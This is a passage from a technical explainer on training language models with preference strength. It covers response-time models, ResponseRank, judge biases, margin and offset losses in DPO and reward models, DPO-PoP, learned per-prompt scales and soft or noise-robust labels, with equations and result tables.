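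Their corrected loss also uses the observed time T and a rough first estimate Δ₀, which can come from an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit:

(c − (T − T̂)Δ₀ − ΔT̂)²

The extra term averages to zero if T̂ is correct and cancels most of the error if T̂ is wrong. The remaining error is roughly the product of the percentage errors in T̂ and Δ₀. When both are 10% too high, the final estimate is off by 0.9%.

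Sawarni and colleagues prove that with enough data this works as well as knowing the true average times. For a single pair, their formulas show that reaching the same precision with choices alone takes 1.8 times as many judgements at Δ = 1, about 7 times as many at Δ = 2 and 186 times as many at Δ = 4.

These gains depend on people behaving as the drift-diffusion model predicts, which the experiments don't test. Even the experiment on a large dataset of people's preferences between generated images used choices and response times simulated from that model. In one synthetic test with a = 2.5, the mean squared error was 20.2 with choices alone, 13.2 with the obvious loss and 10.1 with the corrected one. The correction had much less effect on which option the model picked. The average value lost by picking the worse option was 0.376 with choices alone, 0.317 with the obvious loss and 0.309 with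 the corrected one.

Sawarni and colleagues also sketch a way to train a policy directly. A policy's implicit rewards for the two responses differ by βh, so one could run DPO to get Δ₀, then train a new policy by minimising the corrected loss with its βh in place of Δ. They leave testing this to future work.

Two papers from May 2026 use response times to learn from raters with different preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that the population's average preference can be recovered from choices and response times, even without a record of who made each choice. One binary label per person isn't enough to do this in general. The proof assumes that all raters share the same boundary a, which can be estimated from the data. This is a demanding assumption because people differ a lot in how careful they are. The paper also notes that standard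 preference datasets don't yet log response times, although doing so would take little effort; MultiPref is an exception that does log them.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*) study a network that is given a few of a new person's choices and must predict the next one without retraining. They conclude that binary choices make this impossible for some people, even with unlimited examples and expressive networks, and that adding response times solves the problem. However, their proof covers only a one-layer network that averages the person's choices and applies a fixed linear transformation, whereas the average choice is a nonlinear function of the person's utilities. A deeper network could presumably learn to invert this function. Response times help the simple network because the ratio of average choice to average time is linear in the utility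 difference.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank*, by Timo Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that, within a suitable group of comparisons, a faster choice tends to mean a stronger preference. A group might contain only one rater's answers, so that a slow reader's times are never compared with a fast reader's. The same method works with rater agreement or stated ratings, because it uses only the order of the values.

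Training has four steps:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups.
2. Sort each group from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Add an artificial item, the anchor, at the bottom of each list, with a fixed score of 0.
4. Train the reward model so that its score gaps make these lists probable.

The fourth step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. It fills a list from the top, choosing each item from those left with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. Here the items are whole comparisons, and the score of a comparison is the gap s = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l). For two comparisons and the anchor, the probability of the correct list is

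e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1)

If the model predicts a gap of 2 for the stronger preference and 1 for the weaker one, this probability is 0.49, and the loss (minus its logarithm) is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be 0.44 in both cases, because both winners already score higher than their losers.

The anchor keeps the direction of each preference in the loss. It represents a gap of 0, or no preference, so placing every comparison above it requires every winner to outscore its loser. When a group contains a single comparison, the formula becomes e^s/(e^s + 1) = σ(s), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore mix pairs with and without a strength signal.

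A group can also include comparisons from different prompts. The ranking can then show that a rater had a stronger preference between two answers to a dose question than between two poems, which ordinary labels don't show. It doesn't show how many times stronger the preference was. As with Bradley–Terry, the loss can keep falling as the gaps grow, so the method doesn't provide a finite target.

### Checking whether a model has learned strength

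Accuracy on held-out choices tests only whether a model correctly predicts which response is preferred. To test strength, *ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson distance correlation, which takes random pairs of responses and correlates the sizes of the true utility differences with the sizes of the predicted ones. Multiplying all the predictions by a constant doesn't change the score. The measure is useful only alongside accuracy because it ignores direction, so a model that reversed every preference but got the sizes right would score a perfect 1.

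This is the measure on which Bradley–Terry training averaged 0.50 to 0.53 in the simulations with 50 comparisons. The researchers tested ResponseRank in the same simulations, with response times from five groups of very different speeds. As a control, they also shuffled the times. These are the average correlations over 100 runs:

| Simulated choices | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank, all groups pooled | ResponseRank, times shuffled |
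|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Bradley–Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

Accuracy also rose, from 76.9% to 80.8% with Bradley–Terry noise but only from 76.3% to 77.7% with drift-diffusion choices. The smaller gain is probably closer to what would happen with people, because the drift-diffusion model has the most support from psychology.

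The last two columns show that using a bad strength signal is worse than using none. The pooled version does much worse than Bradley–Terry in the paper's own figures, although the paper describes it as slightly better. Grouping by rater is therefore essential when raters differ in speed.

### Results with real raters

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the label itself they used one of the four judgements on each pair, and they tried three strength signals as well as random rankings. They repeated each experiment with 30 random seeds and scored the results on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models recognise good responses:

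| Strength signal | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% | – |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% | +3.0 |
| Stated strength (slight or clear) | 53.2% | +0.6 |
| Response time | 47.2% | −5.4 |
| Random | 47.7% | −4.9 |

Agreement clearly helped, but the improvement from stated strength could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Because there were only two levels to rank, the researchers couldn't pair about a third of the comparisons with one of a different strength, so those comparisons provided no extra information.

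Ranking comparisons by response time did no better than ranking them at random. MultiPref's times cover the whole task, in which raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and gave reasons, so the decision took up only a small part of the recorded time. Within each rater's work, time correlated at 0.47 with text length and only −0.08 with agreement. Grouping the comparisons by length as well as by rater made little difference. This is a fair test of times from an existing dataset, but not of times from a simple interface that records only the choice.

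The comparison between agreement and Bradley–Terry is also uneven, because the agreement score uses all four judgements for each pair, while the Bradley–Terry model uses only one. With agreement, the method matched Bradley–Terry using about 30% fewer pairs but about 2.8 times as many judgements in total.

The extra information can't fully explain the gain, however. When the researchers gave the Bradley–Terry loss the same agreement values as target probabilities, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The ranking itself seems to help, perhaps by reducing the influence of unreliable labels. If the four raters split, the one sampled judgement is quite likely to contradict that of a larger panel, so it helps to know that the pair belongs near the bottom of the ranking. If so, some of the gain comes from knowing which labels to trust rather than how much better a response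 is. The gain also depends on accurate agreement values, since shuffling half of them pushed the score below Bradley–Terry's.

All of these language experiments trained reward models, not policies, so they don't show that a language model trained with the method would write better responses. One could train a policy directly by replacing the score gap with βh, but the paper reports no such experiment. Its policy experiments are in simulated robotics and driving, and they use the true difference in reward as the strength signal. The final reward was higher than with Bradley–Terry in one running task (5,345 against 5,084) and lower in a walking task (2,364 against 2,532). With five runs per setting, most of these differences are within the margin of error.

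*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) trains language models on preferences predicted from behaviour such as mouse movements, along with the confidence of each prediction. Averaged over eight models, ordinary DPO on users' explicit choices barely improved on supervised fine-tuning, winning 49.5% of comparisons and losing 46.3%. Results were similar with a predictor that used the behavioural signals without mouse movements, and the paper concludes that mouse movements provide much of the useful information. But the runs with predicted preferences used a variant of DPO that takes confidence into account, while the runs with explicit choices used ordinary DPO, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the loss.

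### Taking strength from another model

A reward model can supply a strength for every pair without more human labelling, by taking the gap between its rewards for the two responses. Fisch and colleagues train a policy by regression on these gaps. But most reward models learn from binary choices, so their gaps contain no information about strength that wasn't already in those choices. A pair where one response has a spelling error and a pair where one response recommends a dangerous dose would still get similar gaps. If a policy trained on these gaps then matched the reward model's strengths, that would not show that it had learned how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

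The same circularity affects the Pearson distance correlation outside simulations, where nobody knows the true utilities. *ResponseRank* suggests training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset and treating its scores as the truth when evaluating models trained on smaller parts. This can show whether a method reaches the same scores with less data, but not whether those scores reflect how strong people's preferences are. A method that corrected the full-data model's mistakes would score worse.

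Circular gaps can still be useful, because a reward model that is larger than the policy, or has seen more comparisons, may estimate p better than the policy could from its own data. Training the reward model on something other than choices also reduces the circularity. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained some of their reward models to predict helpfulness scores from 0 to 4, so a gap between two predictions reflects the raters' imperfect scale rather than how often they chose each response.

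A model judge is a language model asked to compare two responses. Its probability can come from a number it states or from the probabilities it gives to the words "A" and "B". Either way, the number measures the judge's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who would agree. For example, a judge that is certain about a factual error most raters would miss should give a probability far from p. Li, Li and colleagues reduced the mismatch by training judges to predict p, but that again requires human labels, or simulated ones as in their experiment.

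Judges also have biases that distort the apparent strength. Figures from 2023 put the effect of presentation order on GPT-4's and Claude's verdicts at between 25% and 75%. In HelpSteer2-Preference, human raters chose the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4 also favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. Newer models may do better, but a developer can check for order effects by asking the judge twice, with the order swapped. If a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 60% when it comes second, averaging the two log-odds, 2.20 and 0.41, gives 1.30, or 79%. This removes a constant bias towards the first position, but not a preference for long responses or familiar phrasing.

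As with a reward model, one human label per pair is enough to check whether a judge's probabilities are right on average, but checking the probability for an individual pair requires repeated judgements of that pair. A sample of 200 pairs with 25 raters each would need 5,000 judgements, compared with 250,000 for 10,000 pairs. A developer could use the same sample to test response times and stated ratings.

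## What happens when the loss asks for a larger gap on stronger preferences?

Once a developer has a strength for each pair, the obvious way to use it is to ask for a larger gap on the pairs where the preference is stronger. The margin loss does this by subtracting an amount m from βh:

−log σ(βh − m)

With m = 0, this is the DPO loss. With m = 2, a pair must reach βh = 2 before its loss falls to 0.69, the starting loss for an ordinary DPO pair.

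The idea began in reward modelling, where the difference between two scores replaces βh. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a reward model trained this way, and *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies the idea to DPO.

### What a margin changes

A pair's weight in the gradient, leaving out the constant factor β, is now σ(m − βh):

| βh | Weight, m = 0 | Weight, m = 1 | Weight, m = 2 |
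|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

At βh = 1, a pair's weight in the gradient is 0.27 under DPO, but 0.73 if the loss includes a margin of 2. Strong preferences, which get larger margins, therefore continue to influence training for longer.

None of these weights reaches zero, so the loss keeps falling as h grows, just as it does without a margin. For an isolated pair under idealised continuous training, with time in arbitrary units, βh reaches 2.18 after 10 units without a margin and 3.84 with m = 2. After 100 units, it reaches 4.57 and 6.54 respectively. In the long run, the margin adds about m to βh, which keeps growing with or without it.

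If anything, a margin weakens DPO's regularisation. In Tang and colleagues' approximation for small gaps, a margin of m raises the balance point from DPO's βh = 2 to βh = 1 + e^m, or 8.4 at m = 2. Opposing labels still stop the gap from growing, but at a larger value. If eight of ten raters choose the first response and every label has a margin of 2, the loss is lowest at βh = 3.11 instead of 1.39. The policy's implicit rewards then predict that 96% of raters will choose the first response, when the true figure is 80%.

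Regression on a finite target, as in cardinal DPO, narrows the gap once it exceeds the target. With m = 2 and βh = 4, the loss (βh − m)² lowers βh, while the margin loss keeps raising it. One advantage of the margin loss is that m only has to be a rough minimum. A rating of "much better" has no natural unit, and a developer who codes it as 3 may not want training to aim for exactly 3.

### Margins in reward models

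Llama 2's raters said whether their chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The developers tried two sets of margins and measured how often the helpfulness reward model picked the response that raters preferred:

| Rating | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% (m = 1) | 80.7% (m = 3) |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% (m = 2/3) | 67.5% (m = 2) |
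| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% (m = 1/3) | 60.5% (m = 1) |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% (m = 0) | 54.3% (m = 0) |
| All | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains are small, and the largest is on the clearest pairs. The developers considered those pairs the most important for the final model, so this was a reasonable trade. But the margins also pushed the reward scores towards two extremes, especially when the margins were large, and the developers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this change.

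Lambert notes that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished with scale. One possible reason is that, as the Llama 2 chat model improved, its responses became harder to tell apart and the share of "negligibly better" ratings rose sharply. Those pairs have a margin of zero, so the margin affected less and less of the data.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also found only small gains from adding a margin on the pairs with the strongest preferences, where the responses already differed a lot. Adding a margin across all the data helped more.

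The strength can also go outside the logarithm. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the margin loss with a scaled loss,

−m log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and also from a version that they had first trained to predict helpfulness scores. The figures are scores on the original RewardBench:

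| Loss | From the instruction-tuned model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Both losses give strong preferences more weight, but the margin loss does so mainly late in training. When the two scores are equal, a pair with a margin of 3 gets only 1.3 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 1. When the score gap has reached 5, it gets 6.6 times the weight. By then, the extra weight goes to widening gaps that are already in the right direction. Under the scaled loss, the stronger preference gets 3 times the weight whatever the score gap. This may be why scaling did better here, though the differences are about a point and the table has one score for each setting.

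### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues justify the margin loss by treating each response's reward as its implicit reward plus random noise. With noise that leads to the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the preferred response's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than m is σ(βh − m). Minimising the loss maximises that probability.

This is a good reason to put m where it is, but it doesn't describe how people give ratings. Khorasani and colleagues point out that an exact model of ratings would need a boundary between adjacent categories. If "slightly better" means a noisy difference between 0 and 1, and "better" means one between 1 and 2, then these ratings are most probable at βh = 0.5 and βh = 1.5. Only the top category, which has no upper boundary, would push the gap up without limit. So part of the lack of regularisation comes from treating "slightly better" as "better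 by at least this much".

For the margin itself, Amini and colleagues chose

m = α log(score of preferred response − score of rejected response)

with α = 1 in the main experiments. The logarithm is negative when the scores differ by less than 1, and this has a large effect in their first experiment, on positive film reviews. There a sentiment classifier supplied scores between 0 and 2, with negative reviews below 1 and positive ones above. When the classifier judged one review positive and the other negative, the score gap was at least 1 and m lay between 0 and 0.69. When it gave both reviews the same verdict, the gap was under 0.5 and m was below −0.69.

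At h = 0 a pair's weight works out as g/(1 + g), where g is the score gap:

| Score gap g | m | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

DPO gives all four pairs an initial gradient weight of 0.50. The offset raises the strongest pair's weight by a third and reduces the weakest pair's to almost zero, so in this experiment the method worked more by nearly eliminating the influence of weak preferences than by requiring larger gaps on strong ones.

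They trained GPT-2-large at 14 values of β, sampled twice from each model, and plotted how positive the reviews were against the KL divergence from the starting model. They then counted how many points on the frontier, those that no other point beat on both measures, came from each method. The offset method supplied all of them with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% with 7,500. In a similar test on reducing toxic text, using a model of 2.7 billion parameters, it supplied all of them with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% with 10,000. With 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset method cut it almost by half. The percentages don't measure how far ahead the frontier points were, but the pattern fits the idea that preference strength helps most when there are few pairs to average over.

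Removing the logarithm made the film review model drift further. At a positive-sentiment score of about 0.8, the KL divergence was 0.4 with the logarithm and about 1 without it. Raising α from 0 towards 1 tended to increase both the sentiment score and the drift.

The third experiment used human ratings of Reddit summaries on a seven-point scale. Since the scores were whole numbers, m was 0 for a one-point difference and at most 1.79. At five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1, GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to the DPO model's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is about 5 points, so the offset model has a slight advantage at best.

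### Asking which preference is stronger

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid numerical ratings altogether. A labeller sees two pairs, each with its preferred response marked, and says which of the two preferences is stronger. The pairs can come from different prompts. Their method, DPO-PoP, turns each judgement into the loss

−log σ(βh_s − m), with m = βh_w

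where h_s is the gap on the stronger pair and h_w the gap on the weaker one. Suppose a labeller says that avoiding a dangerous dose matters more than fixing a spelling error. If the model currently has βh = 1.5 on the spelling pair, then 1.5 becomes the margin for the dose pair.

Three precautions keep this stable. Training treats m as a constant, since it could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. A slowly updated copy of the policy supplies m, which is clipped to between 0 and 10. At the β of 0.1 used in these experiments, a margin of 10 corresponds to a gap h of 100, so clipping does more to prevent sudden jumps than to limit drift.

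Chittepu and colleagues tested two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. In iterative sampling, each preference is the stronger of the pair equally often, compared with weaker preferences chosen for it. In random sampling, the labeller gets two preferences chosen at random. Only the stronger one receives a push, so a preference stronger than 90% of the others gets about nine times as many pushes as one stronger than 10%. Random sampling therefore combines a margin with something like the scaled loss.

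They trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's own scores to decide which preference was stronger. Correlation here compares the implicit reward gaps with the true score gaps. The win rates are against ordinary DPO, with a reward model from the UltraFeedback project as judge, and AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for length:

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correlation with true strength | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2 |
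|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 on every pair | 71.2% | 0.29 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| True score gap as margin | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| True score gap as weight | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The model trained with iterative sampling classified far more pairs correctly than the one trained with random sampling, mostly weak ones, but it did worse on strong pairs and wrote worse responses. A developer choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong one for a chatbot. The third and fourth rows reverse the result from Nvidia's reward models. For training a policy, putting the preference strength inside the logarithm worked clearly better than using it as a weight. The order was the same with an 8-billion-parameter model, where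 the win rates were 59% and 52%.

The lead over the true score gaps is harder to explain, because the judgements come from those same scores and contain less information. Training length may account for much of it. The DPO-PoP dataset had two judgements for each original preference, so those models trained on twice as many examples as the others. In a smaller experiment with 7,500 preferences, Chittepu and colleagues varied this number:

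| Judgements per preference | Win rate, iterative | Win rate, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 57% |
| 2 | 68% | 71% |
| 4 | 77% | 77% |
| 16 | 69% | 72% |

With one judgement per preference, DPO-PoP had the same number of examples as the baselines. It did about as well as a constant margin (56%) and slightly worse than the true score gaps (60%). Flipping some of the judgements at random lowered the win rate without changing the amount of training, so the judgements do matter. But ordinary DPO never got the extra training, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

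A more realistic test used 5,000 preferences, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judging which of two preferences was stronger. DPO-PoP won 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while using the true score gaps won 58%. DPO-PoP also scored 12.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 8.9% for DPO. Both had 63% accuracy on held-out pairs. These models also had two judgements per preference.

### A scale for each prompt

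Because judgements may be noisier on some prompts than on others, Khorasani and colleagues combine margins with a scale q for each prompt. There are two places to put it inside σ:

- βh/q − m, which divides only the gap;
- (βh − m)/q, which subtracts the margin first and divides what is left.

In the first version the pair passes its threshold when βh exceeds qm, as it should if m is in units of noise. In the second the threshold stays at m, as it should if m is in units of reward, and q only affects how sharply the loss changes around it. For a pair with m = 2 that has so far reached βh = 1:

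| q | Threshold for βh, first version | Weight, first version | Threshold for βh, second version | Weight, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.31 |

Neither version has a finite target, because the loss keeps falling as h grows. A large q affects the slope in the same way as a small β.

Learning q takes five extra training runs. Khorasani and colleagues split the prompts into five groups and train five pilot policies with ordinary margins, each on four of the groups. They use each pilot to compute βh for the pairs in the group it did not train on. A small network takes a compressed representation of the prompt and outputs q, which must lie between 0.5 and 2 and have a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. They fit this network by minimising the average of −log σ((βh − m)/q) over the pilots' gaps,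 plus a mild penalty on values of q far from 1. They then freeze the network and train the final policy.

Suppose m = 2. If a pilot reached only βh = 1 on an unseen pair, raising q from 1 to 2 lowers that pair's loss from 1.31 to 0.97. If it reached 3, lowering q from 1 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. So q tends to be high on prompts where the pilots fell short of the margin, and the final training pushes less hard on them. Raters may have been inconsistent on those prompts, or the prompts may simply be difficult, and Khorasani and colleagues avoid calling q a measurement of noise.

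### Why one comparison is not enough

Their identification theorem explains why they can't. In the second version, even if the value of (reward difference − m)/q were known exactly for every comparison, the data might not determine the scale q. With only one comparison, where m = 2 and the value is 1, the data can't distinguish a scale of 1 and a reward difference of 3 from a scale of 2 and a difference of 4.

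A second comparison can help determine q. If the same two responses appear once with m = 1 and once with m = 3, the reward difference is the same in both, so the two values differ by 2/q. Comparisons among three responses can also be enough. If A over B, B over C and A over C all have a margin of 1, adding the first two values and subtracting the third cancels the reward differences but leaves a margin of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which determines q. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, the margins cancel too and q stays unknown.

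By the theorem, the scale and the reward differences are determined if and only if no assignment of numbers to responses makes every margin equal the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. If the only data are two responses with a margin of 2, the scale and the reward difference are not determined, because assigning the responses 2 and 0 reproduces the margin.

Prompts in real datasets almost never meet the condition. In the training data from HelpSteer2-Preference, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts have a single pair of responses, and none qualify. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 12 of 22,756 prompts qualify. Extra raters would not help by themselves, because they add no new responses and the dataset combines their ratings into one strength for each pair. The network instead relies on the assumption that similar prompts have similar scales, which is plausible but not supported by the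 theorem.

### Margins, scale or length?

The best results came from a third variant that also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. Without this division, the gap is a sum over tokens, and Khorasani and colleagues prove that two prompts can get different scales just because response lengths vary more on one of them.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3-Preference with margins of 1, 2 and 3 and β = 0.05, adjusted for length where needed. A reward model called Skywork compared the responses with those of a DPO model on two sets of prompts. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared each model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, with an adjustment for length:

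| Method | Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 16.39% |
| Margins | 58.13% | 54.75% | 15.72% |
| Margins and scale, first version | 54.50% | 53.31% | 15.80% |
| Margins and scale, second version | 59.38% | 55.81% | 16.98% |
| Margins and length | 62.00% | 56.56% | 17.83% |
| Margins, scale (second version) and length | 68.00% | 65.31% | 21.62% |
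| SimPO | 61.00% | 58.94% | 15.30% |

They selected the full method on the 400 prompts, so 65.31% is the fairer of its two win rates. Its responses were slightly shorter than DPO's, so a judge's preference for longer responses can't explain its wins.

Margins alone raised the win rate by only about 5 points on the 800 prompts and lowered the AlpacaEval score. Adding only the scale or only the length adjustment gave another point or two, while adding both gave more than 10. In a direct comparison, the full method beat the version without a learned scale 57.69% of the time, with a 95% interval of 54% to 61%.

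The scale therefore seems to matter mainly when the gaps are per token. This is less certain than it looks, because the fourth row's scale came from 1-billion-parameter pilots and the full method's came from 8-billion-parameter pilots. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, where both scales came from the same pilots, the win rates on the 800 prompts were 50.62% for margins alone, 55.88% with the second version of the scale and 61.50% for the full method.

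All the main results come from one random seed. The five pilots took about 1,130 training updates, compared with 150 for the final policy, and no DPO run had that much computation. A developer who already has the pilots can reuse them, but training them for a single model takes a lot of computation to set a number for each prompt.

SimPO, a method from 2024, is useful here because strength plays no part in it. It gives every pair the same margin, drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens. In Khorasani and colleagues' version the loss is

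−log σ(2.5 × (average log-probability per token of y_w − that of y_l) − 1.375)

so a pair passes its threshold when the averages differ by 0.55, whether the rejected response has a clumsy sentence or a lethal dose. On the 800 prompts SimPO did slightly better than the version with strength-based margins and length adjustment (58.94% against 56.56%), though it did worse on AlpacaEval. In the DPO-PoP experiments, too, a margin of 1 on every pair won 54.9% of comparisons with DPO without improving the correlation with true strength at all. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, go further in this direction. They add a term that penalises any pair whose gap is below the median, filter out doubtful pairs and rearrange the training batches, and report better win rates than DPO on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, again with no ratings of strength.

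Some of the benefit of margin losses must therefore come from pushing harder on every pair. Chittepu and colleagues' results suggest that preference strength also helps. Using the true score gaps as margins raised the win rate from 54.9% to 61.3%, although those margins may also have been larger on average. Khorasani and colleagues did not run the full method, with scale and length adjustment, using the same margin on every pair, so there is no such comparison for it.

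## What happens when labels are probabilities or the loss is less sensitive on some pairs?

A margin changes how large a gap a pair must reach, but the loss still treats the label as certain and keeps falling as h grows. A soft label drops that certainty. If q is the probability that a rater prefers the first response, the loss for one pair is

−q log σ(βh) − (1 − q) log σ(−βh)

When the label is a probability q that the first response is better, the loss equals DPO's average loss over many raters, a share q of whom choose that response. Both are therefore lowest at βh = log(q/(1−q)), where h is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios against the reference model. At q = 0.9, βh is 2.20, so h is 22 when β = 0.1. With a hard label (q = 1), the loss keeps falling as h grows, so h has no finite target.

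A soft label q gives each response in a pair some probability of being the preferred one, so β can regularise without anyone collecting dissenting votes. The methods differ mainly in where q comes from and whether they use it as a target or only as a weight.

### One rate for every pair

Conservative DPO gives every pair the same soft label, 1 − ε, where ε is a guess at how often labels are wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, named the method in 2023. At ε = 0.1, the target is βh = 2.20 for every pair, whether the rejected response contains a spelling error or a dangerous dose. IPO also has one target for every pair, βh = 0.5, which conservative DPO would match at ε = 0.38.

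Label smoothing allows for labelling errors but doesn't correct them. Suppose every rater prefers the first response, but accidents flip 10% of the labels. The first response is then recorded as preferred in 90% of labels, and smoothing each label by another 10% lowers the average target to 82%, so the errors are counted twice.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the flips instead. Writing L(t) for −log σ(t), their loss is

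((1 − ε)L(βh) − εL(−βh))/(1 − 2ε)

The robust DPO loss, averaged over random label flips at rate ε, equals the DPO loss on the clean labels. Because it subtracts a term for the reversed label, it works like a soft label above 1, such as 1.125 at ε = 0.1. For a pair with a single label, the push towards a larger implicit reward gap never drops below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at the same ε, and the loss has no lower limit. Robust DPO therefore removes the bias caused by flipped labels but regularises even less than DPO.

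The correction also needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds imply that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

One experiment tested the methods on positive film reviews written by GPT-2-large, after 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs were flipped. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO's reviews averaged 0.99 on a sentiment classifier, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. DPO with the flipped labels scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82.

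Smoothing did worse than no correction because it gives a weaker push in the right direction. At h = 0, with six correct labels for every four wrong ones, the average push is 0.1 for DPO, 0.5 for robust DPO and, assuming it used the same 40% rate, only 0.02 for conservative DPO. At that rate, conservative DPO's target is about βh = 0.08, which is very close to the reference policy. Smoothing did help when training a reward model for later reinforcement learning, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, while the robust correction reached 0.94.

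The flips in this test were random and equally likely on every pair, and the researchers knew the rate. None of this is true of real disagreement. Robust DPO would treat a dataset in which 40% of raters sincerely prefer blunt replies the same as one with 40% of its labels flipped, and would train the policy as if nobody liked bluntness.

### A different label for each pair

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, compute a separate label for each pair from the difference g between the two responses' ratings:

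q = σ(γg)

The constant γ sets how quickly q approaches certainty as the rating difference g grows. At γ = 0.5, a difference of 1 point gives q = 0.62 and a difference of 4 points gives 0.88. Putting q into the formula for the target gives βh = γg, so the target gap is proportional to the rating difference. Cardinal DPO, which regresses βh on stated payments, has the same kind of target. One absurd rating affects training less with soft labels than with Cardinal DPO's squared loss, because the soft-label gradient with respect to βh can't exceed 1 in size, while the squared-loss gradient grows with the distance from the target.

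Kim and colleagues trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings, and on SHP, a dataset of Reddit replies, using the readers' votes as ratings. They chose γ by its accuracy on validation data. These are MT-Bench scores out of 10:

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | Margin matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
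| 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

Margin matching made little difference with GPT-4's ratings, but on the Reddit data it improved the larger model, while DPO made it worse. Reddit votes are noisy, and the researchers had sampled pairs evenly across score differences, so the data included many near-ties. On RewardBench, which tests how well models distinguish good responses from bad ones, the 7B models scored 73.0 with DPO and 75.6 with margin matching, although the score on safety prompts fell from 73.7 to 71.1. These comparisons were between soft and hard labels, so some of the gain could come from softening the labels at all, which a constant smoothing rate would also do.

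### Shrinking the push on weak pairs

Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use q differently. They replace the preferred response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(y₁|x)^q · π(y₂|x)^(1−q), and swap the weights for the rejected response. After taking logarithms and subtracting, the DPO loss becomes

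−log σ(β(2q − 1)h)

This is DPO with β multiplied by 2q − 1, which is 0.2 at q = 0.6 and 0.9 at q = 0.95. At q = 0.5 the pair has no influence. (The paper's abstract describes the loss as approaching zero in this case, but it is the gradient that does. The loss stays at 0.69.)

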